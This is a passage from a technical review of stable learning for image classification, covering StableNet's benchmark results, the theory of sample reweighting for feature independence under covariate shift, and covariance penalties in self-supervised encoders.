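- VLCS has five classes of object that four older photograph collections share: PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech and Sun.
- NICO has 19 classes, each in ten contexts. Some contexts are backgrounds, such as "on grass", and others are postures, such as "running". They differ from class to class.
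- MNIST-M has handwritten digits blended into patches of photographs. The patches come from 200 photographs, and each photograph counts as one domain.

In the balanced setting, a network trains on three domains of roughly similar size and is tested on the fourth. The unbalanced setting makes one training domain five times as large as each of the others. In the flexible setting, the training and test domains also differ between classes. The adversarial setting links each class during training to a background that belongs to another class at test time.

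The PACS and VLCS experiments used a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The NICO experiments used a ResNet-18 with random initial weights, and the MNIST-M experiments used a much smaller network with four convolutional layers. The unbalanced and flexible results are averages over three runs.

The table gives the percentage accuracies that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. The competing methods shown need no domain labels. RSC suppresses the features that most influence a prediction, which forces the network to use others. JiGen also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images. DG-MMLD clusters the images into domains and trains the encoder to remove information about which cluster an image came from.

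| Setting | Test set | ERM | Best rival | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | PACS | 79.90 | 85.15 (RSC) | 84.69 |
| Balanced | VLCS | 72.48 | 76.18 (DG-MMLD) | 77.65 |
| Unbalanced, 5:1:1 | PACS | 72.93 | 76.06 (RSC) | 79.66 |
| Unbalanced, 5:1:1 | VLCS | 61.54 | 64.54 (JiGen) | 67.99 |
| Unbalanced and flexible, 5:1:1 | PACS | 39.02 | 42.65 (DG-MMLD) | 45.14 |
| Unbalanced and flexible, 5:1:1 | VLCS | 73.77 | 78.96 (DG-MMLD) | 79.15 |
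| Unbalanced and flexible, 5:1:1 | NICO | 51.71 | 57.59 (RSC) | 59.76 |
| Adversarial, 95% linked | MNIST-M | 66.11 | 71.39 (DG-MMLD) | 75.46 |

### How strong the results are

StableNet beats ERM in every row, by 4.8 to 9.4 percentage points. Its advantage over the best competing method is less consistent. It leads by only 0.19 points on VLCS in the flexible setting, and it trails RSC by 0.46 points on balanced PACS. The balanced PACS scores for the competing methods come from their original papers, so the training conditions may have differed.

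If the gains come from removing dependence, they should grow as the training data become more unbalanced. On PACS, StableNet's lead over ERM is 4.8 points with balanced domains, 4.9 at a ratio of 2:1:1, 4.4 at 3:1:1 and 6.7 at 5:1:1. Only the lead at 5:1:1 stands out, and the more unbalanced training sets are also smaller. When sketches are the test domain, for example, the network trains on 4,088 images at 2:1:1 but only 2,858 at 5:1:1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on balanced data to correlations between relevant and irrelevant features, which remain even when the domains are similar in size. Unequal weights might also reduce overfitting more generally.

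In the flexible version of PACS at 5:1:1, all the training sketches are of elephants, guitars, horses or houses. All the test sketches are of dogs, giraffes or people, and they make up about two thirds of the test images. A network that has learned to associate sketches with elephants will do badly, which helps to explain why ERM reaches only 39.02%. Weighting cannot supply missing combinations such as sketches of dogs, so the test falls outside the covariate-shift theory of Xu and colleagues, which requires the same combinations to be possible in training and test data. StableNet's gain of 6.1 points suggests that partial rebalancing can help even when combinations are missing.

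Comparisons between ratios mean little in the flexible setting, because the test domains change as well. On VLCS, ERM scores 73.77% at 5:1:1, 36.49% at 2:1:1 and 63.93% at 1:1:1.

MNIST-M gives the clearest evidence that the gain depends on the spurious correlation, because Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of that correlation in steps. They divided the 200 backgrounds among the ten digits and made one background dominant for each digit. At test time, each digit appeared on the backgrounds originally assigned to another digit.

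| Share of the dominant background in training | ERM | StableNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | 96.93 | 97.35 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 93.76 | 95.33 | 1.57 |
| 60% | 91.93 | 93.49 | 1.56 |
| 70% | 88.13 | 91.24 | 3.11 |
| 80% | 81.48 | 87.04 | 5.56 |
| 90% | 68.43 | 75.69 | 7.26 |
| 95% | 66.11 | 75.46 | 9.35 |

The gain rises almost steadily with the strength of the link, as the hypothesis predicts. Between random backgrounds and the 95% link, ERM loses 30.8 points and StableNet loses 21.9, so the weights prevent only about 29% of the loss. The method may also work unusually well on this small network because the last hidden layer has just 16 features, which form 120 pairs, about a thousandth of the number in ResNet-18.

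Several details make the size of the gains uncertain. The tables don't show how much results varied between runs, and some test sets are small. StableNet's largest gain on unbalanced PACS, from 68.41% to 80.16% on art paintings, amounts to about 48 more correct classifications among 407 images. Zhang and colleagues ran JiGen, DG-MMLD and RSC with the settings from those methods' original papers and did not retune them for unbalanced data. On the code page for *StableNet*, they warn that results can vary with the training settings, software, hardware and random seed, and that the method needs careful tuning.

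Zhang and colleagues mapped the pixels that influenced each model's predictions. These pixels were mainly on the object for StableNet, but not for the ordinary ResNet-18. This fits the intended mechanism, but a few selected images can't show how often it operates.

### Linear against nonlinear independence

To test whether nonlinear dependence matters, Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of StableNet on NICO, one that used random cosines and one that removed only linear correlations. They also varied the number of random functions, from a sample covering 30% of the features to ten functions per feature. The results appear only in charts, which show that the nonlinear version was more accurate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nonlinear dependence is common in visual features and prevents networks from learning the true relation between images and labels.

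Replacing raw features with random cosines helped, at least on NICO. Both versions learn weights in the same way and train the same kind of network on the same data, so the advantage comes from that replacement.

It is weaker evidence about the reason. Zhang and colleagues did not report how much dependence remained under either version, so the link between lower dependence and higher accuracy is an inference. Cosines change more than the type of dependence that the weights can remove. They are bounded, while a few very large feature values can dominate an ordinary covariance. They also change the scale of the loss, so the two versions may need different learning rates. A useful control, which Zhang and colleagues do not report, would shuffle the learned weights among the images in each batch. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from unequal weighting in general and not from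 independence.

### The cost of making every feature independent

StableNet treats all pairs of features alike because the labels don't show which features are spurious, so it also removes dependence that does no harm. Suppose one feature records the shape of an animal's ears and another the shape of its muzzle, and each can be dog-like or cat-like. Both features are relevant, and they agree in 950 of 1,000 images. Making them independent requires a weight of 10 for each of the 50 images in which they disagree and about 0.53 for each of the other 950. Those 50 images carry half the total weight, though many of them may show unusual breeds or partly hidden animals, or be encoded incorrectly. For estimating an average, the weighted set is about as precise as 190 equally weighted images.

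Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) describe a major limitation of reweighting in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*. When relevant variables depend strongly on one another, making them independent requires very unequal weights, and the fitted model then varies more from one sample to another. They also point out that a finite sample almost never permits exact independence, so a model can still rely substantially on spurious variables.

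Their remedy estimates the probability μᵢ that variable i is relevant. It multiplies the covariance of variables i and j by 1 − μᵢμⱼ, then squares the result. If both probabilities are 0.9, the pair's penalty falls to less than 4% of its full value, but if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, about 83% remains. Only the linear version alternates between estimating relevance and updating the weights, because the nonlinear version obtains its weights from a classifier, which cannot easily use the estimates of relevance.

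Other researchers also aim for independence but compute the weights differently. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, average several sets of weights to reduce the variance. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) aims to measure how much each feature matters to a model. It computes separate weights for each feature, so no single set of weights has to make all the features independent at once. In a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, it recalculates the weights at each branching point.

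## Why should independence protect a predictor from shift?

A more precise version of the earlier example with the label Y = S² shows the benefits and drawbacks that independence can have. S again takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. The spurious feature V is 0 or 1 and now equals Y in 90% of training examples for each value of S.

S and V are still uncorrelated, so weights that only remove covariance change nothing. A least-squares regression of Y on S and V gives S a slope of zero and V a slope of

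Cov(V, Y) / Var(V) = 0.178 / 0.232 ≈ 0.77.

The fitted model predicts 0.95 when V is 1 and 0.18 when V is 0. Its mean squared error is 0.086 in training. If V later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the error rises to 0.67, three times the error from always guessing the average label. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that a linear model gives V a non-zero slope if V is uncorrelated with S but correlated with a part of the label that is nonlinear in S.

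The weights p(s)p(v)/p(s, v) make S and V fully independent:

| S | V | Share of training data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.70 |
| −1 or 1 | 0 | 6.7% | 3.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3% | 6.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 0.41 |

In the weighted data V no longer predicts the label, so its slope is zero. The predictor outputs 2/3 for every example, because V was its only useful input and a linear model has no term for S². Its error is therefore 0.22 whether V agrees with the label 90% of the time or 10%. The unweighted predictor is better when V agrees with the label more than about 71% of the time.

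Ordinary importance weighting avoids this loss when something is known about the test data. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) describes the classic method, which uses a small validation set from the test distribution to estimate how much more or less common each example is in testing than in training. If agreement between V and Y falls to 10% in testing, the right weights are 9 for examples where they disagree and 1/9 for the rest. With these weights, the regression learns a slope of −0.77 for V and has a test error of 0.086. Independence weights are for cases where nobody knows how V's agreement with Y will change.

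### Effective sample size

Unequal weights also waste data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted data do. The usual formula, which Yu and colleagues used in their 2022 paper on sparse variable independence, is

n_eff = (∑ᵢ wᵢ)² / ∑ᵢ wᵢ².

For the weights in the table, it is about 39% of n. It falls quickly as V becomes a better predictor, to about 4% of n if V agrees with the label 99% of the time.

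More variables make this worse. Suppose the data contain ten independent copies of the pair S and V, so there are twenty variables. The weight of an example is then the product of ten weights like those in the table, and the effective share is 0.39 to the tenth power, which gives a million examples an effective sample size of about 76.

### The role of a misspecified model

If S² is available as an input, least squares gives it a slope of 1 and gives V a slope of 0, without any weights. The problem in the example is that the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relation between inputs and label. A correctly specified model that has learned this relation precisely is unaffected by covariate shift.

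Kuang and colleagues built their weighting method around this problem. They write the label as

Y = Sβ + g(S) + noise,

where g(S) collects the nonlinear terms and interactions that a linear model omits. V has no effect on the label, but if it is correlated with g(S), regression uses it as a stand-in for the missing term. That helps while the correlation lasts. When the correlation changes, V becomes a source of error.

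If S and V are fully independent, V is uncorrelated with g(S) for any function g. Bounded variables are independent if every power of one is uncorrelated with every power of the other. Kuang and colleagues considered this condition infeasible in practice, so their method uses only the first powers, which is ordinary decorrelation, though they note that an analyst can include higher ones. In the worked example, the dependence first appears between S² and V, so their decorrelation penalty is already zero and does not change the weights.

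Another problem is that the method chooses the weights and slopes together to minimise the weighted prediction error, so it can reduce that error by giving less weight to examples that fit badly. In the worked example, those are the cases where V and the label disagree, which need more weight.

In simulations, though, first powers were often enough. Kuang and colleagues generated ten variables, five of them relevant, and selected training examples so that one irrelevant variable correlated with the label. With 2,000 examples, weighting cut the error in the slopes of the irrelevant variables from 0.332 to 0.077. Across many test distributions, the average prediction error fell only from 0.514 to 0.473, but its standard deviation fell from 0.090 to 0.012. Weighting improved the slopes much less when there were more variables. In a slightly easier setting, the slope error for irrelevant variables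 fell from 0.243 to 0.052 with ten variables, but only from 0.661 to 0.606 with forty.

The weighted model did worse than ordinary regression when the spurious correlation kept its direction and most of its strength, and much better when the correlation reversed. The same pattern appeared in real data on air pollution in ten US states. Kuang and colleagues trained on one state, and weighting helped only in states whose weather differed a lot from that state's. They used data from four of the ten states to tune the methods, so the test distributions were not entirely unknown.

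### Correlated inputs magnify small errors

*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* gives a related reason to remove dependence, which holds even when every variable is relevant. Suppose the true relation is linear apart from an error of at most δ. Even with unlimited data, the error in the fitted slopes can be as large as δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the inputs.

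For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, this eigenvalue is 1 − |ρ|. The slopes are off by at most δ if the inputs are uncorrelated, but can be off by as much as 10δ if the correlation is 0.99. An error that raises one slope and lowers the other barely affects predictions while the two inputs move together, so training does little to correct it. If the inputs stop moving together after the shift, the same error has its full effect on predictions.

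Weights can bring γ close to 1, but they increase the effect of random noise. The second part of the error is proportional to

√(E[w²] / n) · σ / γ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the average weight is 1. Since E[w²] equals n divided by the effective sample size, the noise term depends on the effective sample size and not on n. Reweighting pays only if it removes more bias than it adds variance.

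The paper's simulations seem at first to fit this account. With ten inputs correlated in pairs at 0.9, weighting reduced the average prediction error from 1.574 to 1.269 with 10,000 examples. With 500 examples it made almost no difference (1.382 without weights, 1.385 with them).

However, the paper's description of the simulation cannot explain the gain. The supposedly nonlinear part of the label is a weighted sum of the inputs, which is linear. The label is therefore a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and with enough data least squares finds the same slopes however the samples are weighted. Either the experiment used a different term, or the improvement has some other cause. The paper's test on house prices does not have this problem. After training on houses built from 1900 to 1919, weighting made little difference for the first two test periods but helped for the four later ones.

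### Which variables matter under covariate shift

Xu and colleagues turned these ideas into a general theory. Their central concept is the minimal stable variable set, the smallest set of inputs S for which

E[Y | S] = E[Y | X],

where X is the list of all inputs. Once the variables in this set are known, the others do not change the expected label. In the worked example the set contains S alone.

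Under covariate shift, the relation of Y to X stays fixed, so E[Y | X] is the same function in training and testing. A flexible model that uses only the minimal stable variable set can therefore be as accurate on the test data as one that uses every input. This holds if accuracy depends on the expected label, as it does for squared error and for binary classification with the usual loss.

The set is unique if every combination of input values can occur, but otherwise it may not be. If V agreed with the label in every training example, both {S} and {V} would satisfy the definition, and we couldn't tell from the data which would still predict the label after a shift.

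Some variables outside the minimal stable variable set still carry information about the label Y. For instance, an input might affect how widely Y varies but not its average. Such an input would be left out of this set but would belong to the Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes the rest uninformative about Y. Xu and colleagues see this difference as an advantage, because finding the Markov boundary usually requires tests of conditional independence, which are notoriously difficult.

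### What weighted regression drops and keeps

The theory covers regression with weights that make all inputs mutually independent. Given unlimited data and perfect weights, two results hold:

- Any such weights give a slope of zero to every variable outside the minimal stable variable set.
- For each variable inside the set, there are some such weights that give it a non-zero slope.

The proof of the first result is short. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they leave the relation of Y to X unchanged. If variable Xᵢ is outside the set, the expected label is a function f of the other variables, X₋ᵢ. In the weighted data,

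Cov(Xᵢ, Y) = E[Xᵢ f(X₋ᵢ)] − E[Xᵢ] E[f(X₋ᵢ)] = 0,

because Xᵢ is independent of X₋ᵢ. All covariances between inputs are also zero, so the slope of Xᵢ is just Cov(Xᵢ, Y) / Var(Xᵢ), which is zero. Nothing in the argument requires f to be linear.

The argument requires Xᵢ to be independent of all the other variables taken together. Pairwise independence, which StableNet aims for, is not enough. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, S₁ and S₂, and V agrees with the label 90% of the time. The inputs S₁, S₂ and V are pairwise independent, yet linear regression gives V a slope of 0.8.

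The second result is weaker than it may look, since it promises only that suitable weights exist. In the worked example, the weights p(s)p(v)/p(s, v) give S a slope of zero, because S and S² remain uncorrelated. Weights that also make S = 1 three times as common as S = −1 would give S a slope of 0.2. (Xu and colleagues require each weighted variable to have a mean of zero, which would rule out these weights. Their proof does not use that condition, and a regression with an intercept does not need it.)

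Keeping a variable matters because Xu and colleagues treat weighted regression as a way to select variables, not as the final predictor. One can then train a flexible model on S alone. In the worked example, that model would learn S² and make no errors at any level of agreement, while the weighted regression never does better than 0.22.

Their simulations followed this plan with ten variables, five of them relevant, and 10,000 examples. The density-ratio method from *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* ranked the five relevant variables above the five irrelevant ones in all eight rankings that Xu and colleagues list. A small neural network trained on the top five then had the lowest error under shift. Linear decorrelation did less well when the label was a complex function of the inputs and the spurious correlation was strong. The conditions were favourable, though, because Xu and colleagues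 selected exactly five variables for every method, a number unknown in practice, and neighbouring relevant variables had a correlation of only about 0.24 before examples were selected.

### Finite data and imperfect weights

Real weights come from a finite sample and are never exact. Let b be the slopes under the ideal weights with unlimited data, and b̂ the slopes from n examples with estimated weights. For a large enough n, Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ᵗ,

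‖b̂ − b‖² ≤ 4δσ²(d + 2√(td) + 2t) / (nD) + 8δB²C²(1 + ε)(1 + √(8t))² / (nD²) + 4ε²M / D² + o(1/n).

Here d is the number of variables, σ measures the noise, and δ is now an upper limit on the estimated weights. B limits the length of the input vector, C limits the error of the linear model, and M is a constant. The typical error of the weights is ε, the square root of their mean squared error. Finally,

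D = Λ − ε√(E‖X‖⁴),

where Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix.

The first two terms come from limited data and shrink in proportion to 1/n. The third comes from errors in the weights, and more data reduces it only if the weights also improve. Irrelevant variables have slopes of zero in b, so the bound also limits how much the model can rely on them.

The bound holds only if D is positive, which is a strict condition when there are many features. If d features have mean zero and variance 1, and the weights preserve each feature's distribution, then Λ is 1 and √(E‖X‖⁴) is at least d, so ε must be less than 1/d. With ten features, the typical error in a weight must be below 0.1, compared with an average weight of 1. With the 512 features of ResNet-18, it must be below 0.002, and weights learned from batches of 128 images can't be that accurate.

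### When the shift is not a covariate shift

Even weights that make the features exactly independent do not protect a predictor if the relation between inputs and label changes. Suppose in the worked example the label is S² in only 80% of cases and the opposite value in the rest, and V copies this noisy label 90% of the time. V now carries information about the label that S does not have, so it belongs to the minimal stable variable set. Weights that make S and V exactly independent reduce the slope of V only from 0.79 to 0.67. If V later stops copying the label, the predictor fails almost as badly as it would without the weights.

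Weights based on the inputs can therefore remove the link between a spurious feature and the label only if the feature follows the cause of the label rather than the label itself. When a photographer sees a dog and takes it to the beach, the background follows the cause. If someone labels an unclear photograph by looking at the background, the background is linked to the label itself, and no such weights can remove the link.

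### Why a deep encoder falls outside the theory

The theorems concern a fixed list of variables, but a deep encoder creates its own, and they change with every training step. If the encoder computes S + V and S − V instead of S and V, the expected label depends on both features. Both then belong to the minimal stable variable set, so the theorem doesn't justify dropping either.

An encoder can also turn a covariate shift into another kind of shift. It discards information, so the relation between label and features may change even when the relation between label and image is stable. In the worked example, if the encoder keeps only V, the relation between V and the label reverses, and the probability that Y is 1 when V is 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.18.

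The requirement that every combination of values be possible is also doubtful for learned features. If two features detect the same pattern but one has a higher threshold, the stricter feature is never active without the other, so no sample weights can make them independent.

A linear model relies on V because it cannot compute S², but a deep network can learn to compute S², so it need not be misspecified in this way. If the network is large enough to fit all the training labels exactly, it can reach zero loss under any positive sample weights, and it can do so with many different solutions. The sample weights can still influence which solution training finds, but the theorems about least squares do not cover that process.

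A smaller gap is that E[Y | X] is not well defined for more than two classes, as Xu and colleagues note, while StableNet's test sets have between five and 19. For fixed variables, this gap can be closed by making the stronger assumption that V adds no information about the label once S is known. If weights make V independent of S, V is then independent of S and the label jointly. The usual classification loss is convex in the outputs of a linear final layer, so replacing V with its average cannot increase the expected loss.

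Weighting may still help a deep network, but support for StableNet has to come from experiments. In 2025, Yu and colleagues likewise described the extension of these methods to deep learning as empirical.

### Adding a penalty for unnecessary variables

Later work has tried to fix the linear methods' own difficulties. In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, Yu and colleagues combine weights with sparse selection, which penalises a model for each variable it uses. The weights then only have to weaken the link between relevant and irrelevant variables, and the penalty removes what remains.

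Their theorem uses the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the slopes. It selects the right variables with a probability that approaches 1 if, for every irrelevant variable V,

|Cov(V, S) · Cov(S)⁻¹ · sign(β)| < 1,

where S is the list of relevant variables and β their slopes. Suppose there are five uncorrelated relevant variables with variance 1 and positive slopes. If V has a covariance of 0.3 with each of them, the expression equals 1.5 and the condition fails. Weights that halve those covariances bring it down to 0.75, which is enough.

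The result covers only linear dependence. Its proof requires the omitted nonlinear term to be uncorrelated with both S and V. If the label in the worked example were S + S², V would easily satisfy the printed inequality because its covariance with S is zero, but the lasso would still keep V as a proxy for S². The weights therefore still have to remove nonlinear dependence.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which the relevant variables had correlations of 0.9. They trained on one distribution and tested on many, including some where the spurious correlation reversed. The table gives the average prediction error.

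| Method | Linear model, 1,000 examples | Linear model, 2,000 examples | Neural network, 25,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.435 | 0.428 | 0.249 |
| Sparse selection only | 0.498 | 0.471 | 0.176 |
| Linear decorrelation weights only | 0.586 | 0.421 | – |
| Density-ratio weights only | 0.601 | 0.433 | 0.231 |
| Weights and selection, one pass | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.126 |
| Weights and selection, repeated | 0.356 | 0.357 | – |

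With 1,000 examples, both earlier weighting methods did worse than ordinary regression. Linear decorrelation could reduce the effective sample size to about a tenth of the original. Sparse selection alone did not help the linear model either, but combining it with weighting did. Repeating the procedure, so that the weights need not remove correlations among relevant variables, added a smaller gain. Part of the advantage probably comes from the final step, in which Yu and colleagues fit a new model to the selected variables and so avoid the variance of the weighted regression.

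### Random weights in place of independence

He and colleagues dropped independence as the goal. Weights that depend only on the inputs leave the relation between Y and X unchanged, but they can change the relation between Y and V when V is considered alone. In the worked example, weights that lower the agreement between V and the label to 70% reduce V's slope from 0.77 to 0.36. A slope that changes this easily under reweighting is a sign that the variable is spurious.

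At each training step, the method draws several random weighting functions and treats each weighted version of the data as a separate environment. It then penalises the model unless its parameters are close to the best ones for every environment. This penalty comes from invariant learning, a family of methods that normally need data from several real sources.

A theorem supports this idea by showing that the slope of V varies more than the slope of S across random weights. But it assumes that the correlation with the omitted term g(S) varies more for V than for S, and that the weights don't change the variances and covariances of the inputs. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the theorem's practical relevance depends on how often they hold.

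In a simulation with ten variables, the two versions of the method had average squared errors of 0.423 and 0.418, compared with 0.577 for ordinary training, 0.517 for linear decorrelation and 0.594 for density-ratio weights. On the worst test distribution, their errors were 0.591 and 0.623, compared with 1.153 for ordinary training. Creating environments by clustering the inputs also did well, with an average error of 0.491, and it did slightly better than random weights in one other setting. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the invariance penalty, regardless of how the environments are created.

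### Averaging several sets of weights

Yu and colleagues' 2025 method runs the same weighting algorithm ten times from different random starting points and averages the results. Unlike sparse variable independence, it doesn't use the labels to find the weights, and the ten runs can be done in parallel.

Averaging sets of weights makes sense only if the average of two good sets is also good. For linear decorrelation this is true if the weights must also give every variable a mean of zero. Each requirement is then a linear equation in the weights, so any average of two solutions is also a solution. With p variables there are p(p + 1)/2 + 1 equations. If a solution exists and the number of examples, n, is larger than the number of equations, there are infinitely many solutions. For 512 features, the threshold for removing linear dependence alone is 131,329 examples.

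The expected error of the averaged weights has three parts. The first is due to bias, which averaging doesn't change. The second is the variance of a single run divided by the number of runs. The third depends on how similar the runs are, which is why Yu and colleagues start each run from a different point. They found little further benefit from using more than ten runs.

Averaging reduced the mean error of every weighting method in the main simulations, but the error was often still higher than without weighting. With 1,000 examples and strongly correlated relevant variables, averaging reduced the error of linear decorrelation from 0.600 to 0.507, while ordinary regression had an error of 0.393. Even with 15,000 examples, averaged density-ratio weights had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.382 for ordinary regression. The results were better for nonlinear models. With 25,000 examples, averaging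 reduced the error of density-ratio weights from 0.231 to 0.151, compared with 0.249 for an unweighted network.

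## How can an encoder be trained to output independent features?

An alternative to weighting the samples is to add a penalty to the encoder's loss, so that the encoder learns features that depend less on one another. Most of these penalties come from self-supervised learning, where researchers adopted them to prevent collapse, in which every image gets nearly the same representation or all the features vary together. The researchers didn't design the penalties for distribution shift, and few of their experiments test it.

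### The variance-covariance penalty

During training, VICReg and Barlow Twins add a second network, the projector, after the encoder. They compute the loss on the projector's outputs and discard the projector afterwards, so later tasks use the encoder's features. VICReg makes two altered copies of each image in a batch of n. The P outputs for the first copies form an n × P matrix Z, and those for the second copies form Z′. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Radial-VCReg*, write out the loss in full:

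L = λ₁ s(Z, Z′) + λ₂ [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + λ₃ [c(Z) + c(Z′)].

- The invariance term s is the average squared distance between the outputs for the two copies of an image.
- The variance term is v(Z) = (1/P) ∑ⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(Zⱼ) + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. It penalises any output whose standard deviation falls below 1.
- The covariance term is c(Z) = (1/P) ∑ⱼ≠ₖ Cov(Zⱼ, Zₖ)².

If every image gave the same output, s and c would both be zero, but v would be close to its maximum of 1. If the outputs varied across images with variance 1 but were all copies of one another, v would be zero and c would be P − 1. All three terms are low only when the outputs vary across images and are uncorrelated with one another.

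Barlow Twins combines the same aims in a single matrix, which contains the correlation between each output for the first copies and each output for the second copies. Training pushes this matrix towards the identity. Ones on the diagonal mean the two copies agree, and zeros elsewhere mean different outputs are uncorrelated.

### From covariance to pairwise independence

Without a projector, these penalties would remove only linear dependence. For example, if A is −1, 0 or 1 and B = A², the covariance term is already zero even though B depends on A. Mialon and colleagues showed that a nonlinear projector makes the penalty stricter, because its outputs can have zero covariance only if its inputs satisfy a stronger condition than zero covariance. They proved this one layer at a time for a projector whose weights are random and fixed, which means only the encoder can reduce the penalty.

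The first kind of layer applies nonlinear functions to each feature separately. If g₁, …, g_L are those functions, the squared covariances between the functions of A and the functions of B add up to the usual estimate of HSIC, with the kernel

k(a, a′) = g₁(a)g₁(a′) + … + g_L(a)g_L(a′).

The algebra is the same as for random cosines, but with other functions. Projectors generally use rectified linear units, and even one can reveal the dependence in the example, since the covariance of max(A, 0) and B is 1/9. Projectors also use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each value using the batch's statistics. Mialon and colleagues randomised the shift and scale to get a variety of functions. As L grows, the kernel of these functions comes closer to one that can detect any dependence.

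The second kind of layer is linear and mixes the features with random weights. If the weight vectors of different features are orthogonal and have length 1, the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix is the same before and after the layer. For features with equal variances, lowering the covariances of the outputs therefore lowers those of the inputs. Random weight vectors are only roughly orthogonal, but they get closer to orthogonal as the number of outputs grows. With 8,192 outputs, the typical inner product between two such vectors is about 0.01.

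The theorem combines the two results by working backwards through the projector. A low penalty at the projector's output makes the inputs to the last nonlinearity pairwise independent. These inputs are the outputs of a linear layer. Mialon and colleagues use Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem on orthogonal mixtures of independent sources to conclude that this layer's inputs are pairwise independent too. They repeat the argument until they reach the encoder's features.

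This conclusion can hold only approximately. The weight vectors are nearly orthogonal only if the layer is wide, but when a linear layer turns 2,048 features into 8,192 outputs, at most 2,048 of those outputs can vary and be uncorrelated with one another. The theorem gives reason to expect that the penalty will lower HSIC, but doesn't guarantee that HSIC will reach zero.

The theorem also doesn't cover the projectors people use in practice, which are trained along with the encoder. A trained linear layer could remove covariance by rotating the features, as principal component analysis does, without changing the encoder. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that trained projectors stay close enough to their random initialization for the argument to hold approximately.

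### Independence and accuracy on ImageNet

Mialon and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data with each of several methods. To save computation, they averaged HSIC over the pairs within sets of ten features. Two of the methods, SimCLR and DINO, have no covariance penalty. SimCLR pushes apart the representations of different images, and DINO trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself.

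| Method | HSIC | Pairs judged independent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.30 | 38% | 67.8% |
| VICReg | 0.39 | 34% | 68.4% |
| SimCLR | 0.40 | 36% | 67.7% |
| DINO | 0.38 | 35% | 70.4% |
| Training with labels | 0.20 | 33% | 78.1% |

HSIC with Gaussian kernels can't exceed 0.25, so these values must be on some other scale, and only comparisons between them are meaningful. The percentages are also uncertain because Mialon and colleagues give the tests' significance level as 0.5, at which half of all truly independent pairs would fail. This may be a misprint for the usual 0.05.

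HSIC doesn't predict accuracy across these methods. Barlow Twins has a lower HSIC than DINO but is 2.6 points less accurate, partly because DINO trains on more crops of each image. The network trained with labels has the lowest HSIC and the highest accuracy, but also the smallest share of pairs judged independent. Within a single method, however, Mialon and colleagues found that versions with lower HSIC tended to be more accurate.

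In their experiments, wider projectors gave lower HSIC, as the theorem suggests, and deeper ones gave higher HSIC. Random projectors made the features more independent than learned ones did, but most led to lower accuracy. This is probably because a learned projector can discard the details in which two copies of an image differ, such as colour or position, while a random projector forces the encoder to discard them.

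Mutual independence improved much less. dHSIC, which measures dependence among larger groups of features, fell early in training and then levelled off for every method. Its final value was lower for Barlow Twins and VICReg than for the other methods.

### A test with known sources

To test the penalty outside self-supervised learning, Mialon and colleagues used it to separate mixed signals, such as recordings of the same overlapping voices from several microphones. The encoder was a single linear layer, and the loss contained only the variance and covariance terms, computed on the output of a random projector that they redrew at every step. The table shows the correlation between the true and recovered sources. Among the comparison methods, whitening removes only linear dependence, FastICA is a standard method for linear mixtures, and Anica trains an encoder against an adversarial network.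 In the nonlinear test, each mixed signal also passed through a nonlinear function.

| Method | Linear, synthetic | Linear, audio | Nonlinear, synthetic | Nonlinear, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | 0.807 | 0.988 | 0.798 | 0.905 |
| FastICA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.899 |
| Anica | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Variance-covariance penalty | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.847 | 0.871 |

The result on the synthetic linear mixture is good evidence that the projector works as the theory predicts. Whitening reaches only 0.807 there, so the rise to 0.999 must come from removing nonlinear dependence. The method mostly fails on nonlinear mixtures, and on audio it does worse than whitening. Pairwise independence is enough to separate linear mixtures but not these nonlinear ones, which require mutual independence. The nonlinear test used a deeper encoder, which at first produced features that looked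 independent but contained little of the sources, so Mialon and colleagues had to add a decoder that reconstructs the mixed signals from the features.

With a learned projector, the method failed even on linear mixtures. This supports the worry that the projector can satisfy the penalty without making the encoder's features independent.

### Matching a Gaussian distribution

A penalty can also specify the whole distribution of the representation. If the target is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction, a perfect match makes all the features mutually independent. Balestriero and LeCun chose this target for LeJEPA because of its implications for later tasks that are unknown in advance.

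Part of the argument concerns linear regression on the learned features. If the features are uncorrelated, the total variance of the fitted slopes is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the features. Two features with variances of 1 give a sum of 2. Variances of 1.8 and 0.2 have the same total but give a sum of 5.6, so the total variance of the slopes across samples is nearly three times as large. Minimising this variance for a fixed total feature variance requires only equal variances and zero covariances. The case for a Gaussian shape comes from a second theorem, about predictors that average the labels of nearby examples. Among distributions with a fixed total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the bias of these predictors. Neither result addresses distribution shift.

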